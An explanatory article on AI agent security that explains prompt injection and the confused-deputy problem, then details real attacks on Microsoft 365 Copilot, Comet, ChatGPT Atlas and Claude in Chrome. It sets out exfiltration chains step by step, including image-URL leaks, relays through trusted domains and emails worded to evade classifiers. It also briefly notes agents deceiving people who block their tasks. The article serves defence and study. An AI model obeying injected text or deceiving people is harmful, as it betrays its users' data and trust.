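# Security failures of AI agents: prompt injection, attempts to persuade people to run malicious code, and weaknesses in agent software

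## How AI agents work, and why text they read can take control of them

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The tools may search the web, read and send email, edit files, run programs or make payments. To use them on someone's behalf, the agent needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on an account. Agents also read a lot of untrusted content, meaning text, images and files that neither the user nor the developer wrote or checked, such as incoming email, web pages and other people's code.

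A language model takes instructions in ordinary language, which anyone can write. If a stranger places a command in an email or a web page, an agent that reads it may carry out the command using its user's accounts and files. Security researchers call this prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows text as an instruction when it should treat the text as data. Another kind of security failure occurs when an agent deceives someone into accepting or running malicious code.

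### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent only takes in tokens (words and fragments of words, encoded as numbers) and produces more tokens. It cannot open a mailbox or delete a file. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The agent software stack carries out the actions. It consists of the program that runs the loop, the connectors to outside services, add-ons, stored memory, credentials and the host machine.

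Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way:

1. The program assembles a prompt. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's developer or operator), a list of the available tools, and the user's request.
2. A server arranges these items in order and converts them into one sequence of tokens, which goes into the model.
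3. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the details to pass to it.
4. If the output is a tool call, the program executes it with whatever credentials and permissions it holds, and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
5. The model runs again on the longer prompt. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer for the user.

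Each item in the prompt has a role, such as system, developer or user, which is supposed to indicate how much weight the text deserves. Some interfaces give tool results a separate role, whereas Claude's, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, puts them in labelled blocks inside messages with the user role. In either case, the result joins the same sequence as everything else and stays there. In Codex, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence that enters at step 4 remains in the input at every later step until the program condenses the conversation to save space.

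Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. The model produces a call to the mail tool. The program logs in with the owner's credentials, fetches twelve messages and appends their text to the prompt. Eleven are routine. The twelfth, from a stranger, asks about wedding cakes, but one sentence in it tells the assistant to forward the latest supplier invoice to an outside address.

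The summary should at most mention that a stranger has made an odd request. But the stranger's sentence is in the same sequence as the owner's request, a few hundred tokens away. If the model next outputs a call to search for the invoice and then a call to forward it, the program will execute both. The mail server will receive the message from a properly logged-in customer. Sending private data out to an attacker is called exfiltration, and here it requires no stolen password or bug in the mail software. If the assistant had also controlled a calendar or a payment card, the stranger could have targeted those instead.

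### Instructions and data in one sequence

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), after seeing examples that Riley Goodside had posted a day earlier. Goodside had asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to forget the translation and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside's instructions warned that the text might contain a trick.

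Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a website builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor types into a command, a visitor can enter a fragment of SQL instead of a username and add a command of their own, such as one that deletes a table. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command with a placeholder and sends the username separately, so the database treats the username as a value whatever characters it contains.

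Willison wanted the same for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data, although one GPT-3 model already accepted the two separately and injections still worked on it. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but did not know how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023, he thought separating instructions from data this way would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the way language models are currently built.

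The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since warned developers against relying on the analogy with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way. A database engine carries out instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query, so developers can enforce the difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can train a model to favour some text over other text, or mark passages as data, but David C regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely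 fixable in the way that SQL injection is.

That argument rests on how the models work, and experiments support it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how several models internally represent who is speaking. They trained a simple classifier to tell roles apart from the model's internal activity, using identical passages of web text wrapped in different role markers so that it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of a model's own reasoning scored 85% on the classifier's measure of "reasoning" with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as coming from the user, so the style of the text overrode its label. The same measure also helped to predict real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make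 agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

An instruction's position also affects whether a model obeys it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) conflicting but harmless instructions, such as two ways of naming the fields in a file. They kept the wording fixed and changed only how each instruction reached the model. When both instructions were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either one obeyed the first. When they were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. When an operator's policy came first and conflicted with a later instruction from the user, a tool result or a saved note, every model tested from Alibaba's Qwen family usually obeyed the later instruction. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly kept to the operator's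 policy when they took an action. These results show that the official ranking of sources is only one of several influences on which instruction a model obeys. The study involved no attackers and no closed commercial models, so it doesn't measure how often an attack would work.

Even with better labels, whether a sentence is an attack would still depend on what the user asked for, so a filter that examines the sentence alone cannot decide. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send a finished report to a certain address. The request is a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only part of the content if the user wants a summary. Similarly, the bakery owner might well ask her assistant to answer routine requests, and a real customer might well want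 a copy of an invoice.

A model can follow an injection even when it is able to recognise it as an attack. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on web pages containing injections, once as detectors and once as agents with a task to do. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in the detection test.

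### Indirect injection, the confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

In Goodside's examples the attacker was the person typing, which is called direct prompt injection. It overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its developer forbids. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, the variant that matters most for agents. The attacker never touches the victim's system, but places the text in content that the agent is likely to fetch. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring software to approve it.

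Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page a user had open. Instructions on the page worked even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers compared processing fetched text to running a stranger's program. They also noted that an assistant that both reads and sends email could pass an injection on to the next mailbox, as a computer worm does.

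Computer security has an older name for a program in the assistant's position, the confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Its compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler was acting for both the company and the customer, with some authority from each, and had no way to keep the two authorities apart.

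A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Hardy's remedy was to tie each permission to the file it was meant for, so that the compiler would write a customer's output using only the customer's rights. The NCSC considers an ordinary deputy fixable in this way but a language model "inherently confusable". David C therefore advises developers to assume that some attacks will get through and to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model. He endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should be unable to do anything the stranger could not.

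Applied strictly, the rule would make many agents useless, since reading strangers' email and then acting on it is what people want them for. A narrower rule of thumb has had more influence. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users against combining three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content; and
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry data out.

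An attacker can make an agent with all three fetch private data and send it away. The bakery's assistant has all three from email alone, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send mail. Removing any one of the three blocks the theft. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an association of AI developers, discusses a similar case and suggests reading mail only from trusted senders, narrowing the agent's access to the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients.

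The third capability is easy to overlook. An agent that cannot send email may still be able to load an image from an outside server or show the user a link, and either can carry stolen data in the web address. Willison noted that vendors had usually dealt with reported attacks by blocking these routes, which left the model as easy to deceive as before. This works when the vendor controls every part of a product, but it does little for people who assemble their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, because two connectors that are safe separately may complete the trifecta together. The trifecta also covers only data theft, and an injected instruction to delete files or buy something can succeed without sending any data out.

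Some newer designs go further and separate instructions from data in the software around the model, where a program can enforce the separation.

### Agents that manipulate people

Attackers can also get into a computer system through social engineering, which means deceiving a person into an action that breaches security, such as opening a file or giving away a password. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues expected hijacked models to act as "automated social engineers", and thought users might trust a search assistant's answer more than they would a phishing email.

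The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested attacks in which a manipulated agent goes on to manipulate people. In one scenario in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, injected text tells an agent to email everyone its user is due to meet. Each email comes from an address the recipient knows and includes the recipient's name and a link that supposedly leads to meeting notes but could lead anywhere the attacker chooses. CAISI added this and two other new kinds of harmful task to an existing test, and it reports that the agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three.

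Agents can cause harm without an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum brief separates attacks on agents from harm that arises when an agent pursues a harmless request in a way the user never intended. For example, an agent can deceive a person who stands in the way of completing its task. Technical limits on the agent help less against this kind of deception. A sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what running code can reach, confines the agent's own commands, but it cannot stop a developer who reads a persuasive message from running the code on another machine.

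### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers express the risk of prompt injection as an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, under a stated set of attacker powers. Attackers differ in how many times they may try, whether they can see how the agent responded, whether they have tailored their text to the particular model, and which channels they can write to. Headlines tend to omit these details, but without them readers can learn almost nothing from the rate about how safe an agent is.

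Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. An attack that works 1% of the time would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Repetition can help less in practice. When CAISI repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to practically 100%, so some of the attacks must have been much harder than the average suggests, and repeating them helped little.

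Tailoring an attack to a particular model can matter more than repeating it. CAISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had done well against known attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from the US and UK governments then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. Against seven agents, injections copied unchanged from real websites succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, while an automated attacker that could revise its text up to 64 times succeeded on 31% to 95%.

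Even the best current defences stop a smaller share of attacks when the attacker can make more queries. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget tested. The number of tries allowed can also change which of two attacks scores higher. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports on two methods for jailbreaking an older model, Vicuna, which scored 32% and 64% under their original test conditions. When the researchers allowed the first method more tries and the second fewer, the scores were 66% and 16%.

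An attack's success rate also depends on what the tester counts as a success. In Chen and colleagues' study, the revised attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 41% of the time when the goal was to corrupt the agent's answer, and 8% of the time when the goal was to make the agent change something, such as a file or a message.

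## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could steal a company's data through Copilot by sending one email to an employee. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. Intruder's vulnerability tracker entry, *CVE-2025-32711*, lists a lower score of 7.5, based on the loss of confidential data but no damage to data or services.

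*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, meaning one that succeeds without the victim opening a file, following a link or doing anything else for the attacker. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of data-extraction attacks he had already seen in a dozen products, and another case of the lethal trifecta.

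### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers an employee's question, a search program looks for relevant documents in the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and on the company's internal sites, then adds them to the prompt. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but the emails it searches can come from anyone.

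The discoverers' own account is Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, reconstruct the attack from public material. It works as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email in ordinary business language, with no attachment.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot about something else, such as the rules on taking leave. The search program rates the email as relevant and adds it to the prompt, next to internal documents.
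3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt and writes it into the web address of an image, which it includes in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The request for the image contains the full address, so the stolen information reaches a server that the attacker controls.

The attack still depended on the employee using Copilot and on the search program retrieving the email. Aim's researchers made this more likely by writing a long email that touched on many everyday office subjects. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. The attacker could take anything in the model's prompt, including earlier messages in the conversation and any files Copilot had fetched, but no other files.

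### The safeguards and why they failed

Microsoft used a classifier to check incoming text for prompt injections before it reached the model. Aim's email got past it because the instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia says such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce. He also considers an email worded like this one inherently difficult to detect.

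A filter was meant to remove links to outside websites from Copilot's output. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for links, headings and images. Markdown has several ways to write a link, and the filter recognised only the usual one. It also let images through for the same reason, and the browser loads images without a click.

The browser also enforced a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the Copilot page could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft services were, and some of these will fetch any address they are given. Aim's researchers first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it required the victim to accept an invitation. They then found a service in Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams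 passed the stolen data to the attacker.

Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email. In the email, the attackers asked the reader not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not name it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

### Microsoft's repair

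Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on June 11. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the flaw and users did not need to do anything. The advisory also lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were harmed. Victims would have been unlikely to notice a theft, so this assurance depends largely on what Microsoft could see in its own systems.

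Customers could not have done much before the repair either. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Companies can stop Copilot from using files they have labelled as sensitive (Microsoft, 2025, *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*), but this only reduces what an attacker could take.

The public accounts give less detail about what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral, relying partly on second-hand reports, write that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked type of link from outside content, and that Microsoft added options to exclude outside messages from some answers.

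### Where the model failed and where the software failed

The model acted as a confused deputy, following a stranger's text as though the employee had written it. Ravia calls this a "scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

The surrounding software allowed the model's mistake to leak data. The search program put an outsider's email in the same prompt as internal files, although the employee had not asked about the email. The page then loaded an image from an address the model had written. Ordinary code controls both steps, so Microsoft could change them without making the model better at spotting attacks. If the software had handled either step differently, the data would have stayed inside the company even if the model had obeyed the email, though the outsider might still have distorted Copilot's answer.

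Copilot could not send email on its own. It could only draft a message in Outlook for the user to approve and send. Microsoft presents this restriction as a safeguard, but loading an image did not require the user's approval.

### Repairs for one attack and repairs for the whole class

Microsoft could have stopped this attack by making the filter recognize the other types of link, or by removing the Teams service from the list of permitted domains. After either change, an attacker could still look for another gap, as Aim's researchers did when they moved from SharePoint to Teams. A better classifier would make all such attacks less likely to work but could not rule any of them out.

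Microsoft describes classifiers as probabilistic defences. It prefers deterministic ones, in which the software's design guarantees that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. In July 2025, the month after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft said that it designs its systems so that a successful injection does not harm customers, and that when someone reports a flaw, it addresses the general class of flaws, including variants.

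One of the two main ways to defend against EchoLeak deterministically is to control what enters the prompt. Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant answer from internal sources by default and use outside ones only when the user asks for them. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. This restriction would make Copilot less useful, because many questions at work are partly about what customers and suppliers have written.

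Alternatively, Microsoft could prevent Copilot and the browser from contacting any address that might pass data to an outsider. In their table of defences, Reddy and Gujral rate strict limits on outgoing requests as stopping zero-click theft and the separation of sources as failing to stop it. The second rating is hard to reconcile with their claim that EchoLeak would fail by design. They ran no experiments, so the table reflects only their reasoning and doesn't settle which approach is better.

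### Later attacks on Copilot

Researchers have since found several more ways to get data out of Copilot, and these give a better test of the two approaches.

| Finding | Microsoft's repair | How the attacker's text got in | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | May 2025 | An email that Copilot retrieved | An image request relayed by Teams |
| SearchLeak | By June 2026 | A link that the user clicked | An image request relayed by Bing |
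| CoSnitch | August 2026 | A link that the user clicked | Copilot's own tool for reading web pages |
| ReLeak (three attacks) | September to November 2026 | An email that Copilot retrieved | An image request relayed by Bing; a link in a file that Copilot created; code that Copilot ran |

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Varonis found in the enterprise version of Copilot's search. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contained the attacker's instructions, which Copilot treated as the user's own search request. Copilot then searched the mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image. A safeguard was supposed to make such images harmless, but it acted only when the answer was complete, and the browser loaded the image while the answer was still appearing. The image request went to Microsoft's search engine,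 Bing, which was on the list of permitted domains. Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address.

A year after EchoLeak, SearchLeak also sent data out through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted. Keeping strangers' emails out of the prompt would not have stopped it, because the instructions arrived as if the user had typed them. Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw as critical, lists it as not exploited and requires no action from customers.

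The CoSnitch attack affected Copilot Personal, the consumer edition, which users can connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Clicking a link was enough to open Copilot and run the attacker's prompt at once (Varonis, *CoSnitch*, 2026). An undocumented setting made this possible, and the researchers learned of it when Copilot mentioned it while explaining why such an attack would not work. Taler's *Reprompt* (2026) had already described another one-click leak in the same edition.

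In Varonis's tests, Copilot found an email containing a password in a connected Gmail account. Copilot could then leak the data by opening a web address that contained it, using the feature that reads web pages for the user. Neither image filtering nor the browser's list of permitted domains would have blocked this, because Copilot made the request itself.

In another part of CoSnitch, hidden instructions on a web page could make Copilot save the attacker's text in its permanent memory when a user asked it to summarise the page. The text would then influence later conversations until the user deleted it. Controls on outgoing data would not have prevented this, because the attack stole no data. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft did not release the fixes until August 18, 2026. Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8, and its advisory again lists no exploitation and no action required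 from users.

In December 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team now belongs to Cato Networks, which bought Aim in September 2025. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) presents the attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak, and in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) explains how they differ. All three begin with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. In one, Bing relays the data in an image request. In another, Copilot saves a document containing a link, and Microsoft's background software follows the link. In the third, Copilot runs code that sends the data out directly from a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access.

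Cato reported these flaws in July and August 2026, and Microsoft had fixed all of them by November 15. The researchers created the attacks themselves, and Cato knows of no real victims, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign".

This record is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it deals with whole classes of flaws. The SearchLeak attack had already used Bing to relay stolen data. Microsoft declared SearchLeak fully mitigated on June 4, and within three months Cato had reported another attack that used Bing. Faisal does not say whether both used the same Bing feature. Microsoft seems to have been closing routes one by one while new Copilot abilities, such as writing files and running code, opened others.

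Keeping outsiders' emails separate from internal data would have stopped EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks, if Copilot also could not fetch internal files after reading such an email. This separation would not have stopped SearchLeak or the theft in CoSnitch unless Copilot had also treated text from a link as untrusted. Controls on outgoing requests could have stopped every theft in the table, but only if they worked and covered images, files, code and web pages. The sandbox in ReLeak was also a deterministic defence, and the researchers got around it.

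To prevent this whole class of theft, the software would therefore have to track untrusted text wherever it goes. Once the prompt contained text that the user did not write, the software would block any outgoing request that could carry private data, or ask the user first. This would inconvenience someone who wants Copilot to read a supplier's email and then look something up online. Microsoft has developed a research design called FIDES that uses information-flow control, an established method of tracking where data comes from and restricting where it can go. In July 2025, Microsoft described this work as a foundation for its next generation of defences.

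## Browser agents: Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and fills in forms for its user, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to email, work and shopping accounts. Comet, from the search company Perplexity, and ChatGPT Atlas, from OpenAI, are browsers with built-in agents. Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, is an extension that adds an agent to Google Chrome.

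Microsoft could respond to each attack on Copilot by closing the route the data had taken. Closing such routes is much harder with a browser agent, because it can open almost any site and type into it. Developers of browser agents have therefore worked hard to make the model itself ignore injected instructions.

### How browsers keep sites apart

When someone logs in to a website, the browser stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, that identifies them on later visits. A person can be logged in to a bank, a mailbox and a discussion forum in three tabs at once. Browsers enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading the contents of another. An attacker who puts malicious code on the forum cannot use it to read the mailbox in the next tab.

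The policy restricts the code in web pages but not the user, who can read a number in one tab and type it into another. A browser agent has the same freedom. If a sentence on the forum gets the agent to open the mailbox, the browser treats this as an ordinary visit by the logged-in user. The agent is then a confused deputy with the user's authority on every site at once.

### The attack on Comet

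In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave showed in *Agentic Browser Security* how a single Reddit comment could let an attacker take over a Comet user's Perplexity account. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request.

In the demonstration, the comment's instructions were behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks it. The user opened the page and clicked the button to summarize it. The agent looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page and had Perplexity send a one-time login password to that address. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password. Finally, it posted the address and the password as a reply to the original comment, where the attacker could read them.

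The same-origin policy did not block the attack because no code from Reddit accessed the mailbox. The attacker also did not need to control a website, since anyone can comment on Reddit.

Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and released a fix, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. By August 13 the attack appeared to have stopped working, and Brave published its account a week later. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. Brave is building a competing agent, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, but Perplexity's attempts to fix the flaw suggest that it was real. Brave described a demonstration and reported no victims.

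Chaikin and Sahib proposed four safeguards:

- The browser should separate the user's instructions from page content when it sends them to the model.
- Something other than the model should check each proposed action against what the user asked for.
- The user should have to approve sensitive actions, such as sending an email.
- Agent browsing should be separate from ordinary browsing, with as few permissions as the task needs.

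Several of these safeguards would have helped the Comet user. The user had asked only for a summary, so the agent had no reason to open Gmail, and asking the user to approve the Reddit reply would have revealed the theft before it was complete. The first safeguard is the hardest to achieve with current models.

### Automated attack search at OpenAI

OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025, two months after Brave's disclosure. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page by one of the Brave researchers, OpenAI adopted several of their recommendations. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials, and a Watch Mode meant to keep the user attentive while the agent is on sensitive sites. Logged-out mode largely restores the separation between sites, because a hijacked agent that opens Gmail reaches only a login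 page, but it also rules out most tasks involving the user's own accounts. Users soon shared successful injections against Atlas, including one that worked through the clipboard.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attempt to find such attacks before outsiders do. OpenAI trained a language model to write injections, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful outcomes. The search works as follows:

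1. The attacking model proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on content that contains it, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary, before it submits a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the browser agent to ignore the injections that succeeded, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

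OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show them. It found injections that steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, including strategies that human testers had missed. In one example, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it found the email and sent the letter to the user's chief executive instead.

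By December 2025, all Atlas users had a version of the agent trained to resist prompt injection. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much it helped. The company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and give the agent narrow tasks.

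### Near-duplicate attacks

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a larger collection of successful attacks often did not produce a safer agent. The researchers ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open-weight models on 560 practice tasks. Against Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

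The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken when there was no injection. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested the results on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks, two of which allowed about 250 revisions of their text. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks. Its last column covers a third generator, which the researchers built themselves.

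| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. He and colleagues attribute this partly to near-duplicate attacks. An attack generator is rewarded when its attacks succeed, so once it finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can reuse it on task after task. Both generators include a measure to encourage variety, but these measures respond to differences in wording, and RL-Hammer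 could satisfy its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist that trick but remain vulnerable to others.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies and scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks the generators had never produced. If a generator kept finding new strategies, its score should have kept rising, but RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training.

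PIPETTE, the researchers' own generator, receives an extra reward for a successful attack, equal to 1 minus the score for how well existing strategies explain it, so a reworded version of a known attack earns almost nothing extra. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, and its attacks produced the most resistant agents in all four comparisons. Its collections were also the largest, so a large collection does no harm if the attacks are varied, although the researchers did not compare collections of equal size.

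The evidence against larger collections is weaker than three out of four comparisons would suggest. The widest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40, and the other three gaps are one or two tasks. On Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's, so those comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of size. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model. The results do show that the number of successful attacks in a training set is a poor predictor of how well the agent will resist new ones.

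Training can also make an agent less useful. An agent that stops whenever a page looks suspicious is safe from injections but doesn't finish the user's task. Supervised training on the two older collections cut Llama's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 40% to about 16%. PIPETTE includes a training method intended to prevent this, which rewards the model for individual words and actions that serve the user's request. With it, both small models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. In the main tests with attackers that could revise their text, the most successful attack on any of three PIPETTE-trained models worked on 10% of tasks, down from 92.5% before training. The attackers also used small models, and stronger ones might do better.

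### Anthropic's first tests of Claude for Chrome

Anthropic has published more figures for its browser agent than OpenAI has for Atlas. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 users in August 2025. Anthropic had already tested the agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in an autonomous mode that did not ask for approval of most actions. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the employer's security team asked for emails to be deleted, and Claude deleted them.

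The safeguards included revised standing instructions, a ban on certain categories of website (such as financial services), and early classifiers that looked for suspicious instructions. They reduced the rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields invisible to people, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without completely reliable protection.

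In November 2025, Anthropic reported results against a stronger attacker, which combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The safeguards from the August launch reduced its success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Improved classifiers, which scanned all untrusted content and altered Claude's behaviour when they found a likely attack, reduced it to 1.4%. They also reduced the rates for three other Claude models from between 12% and 14% to about 2%.

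The 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, so an attacker who kept trying would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

### The 2026 figures and how far they compare

When Anthropic released the finished extension to all paying customers in 2026, it had two layers of protection around the model. Probes, which Anthropic trains to detect injections, scan the result of each tool call and warn Claude about suspicious content. A separate classifier then checks each action Claude is about to take against the user's request and blocks any that do not match.

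Anthropic reports in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that no attack in the older evaluation succeeded against its newest models, even without these two layers. Anthropic replaced that evaluation with stronger attacks from professional testers. The table compares the main results.

| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
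| November 2025, 100 attempts per environment | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
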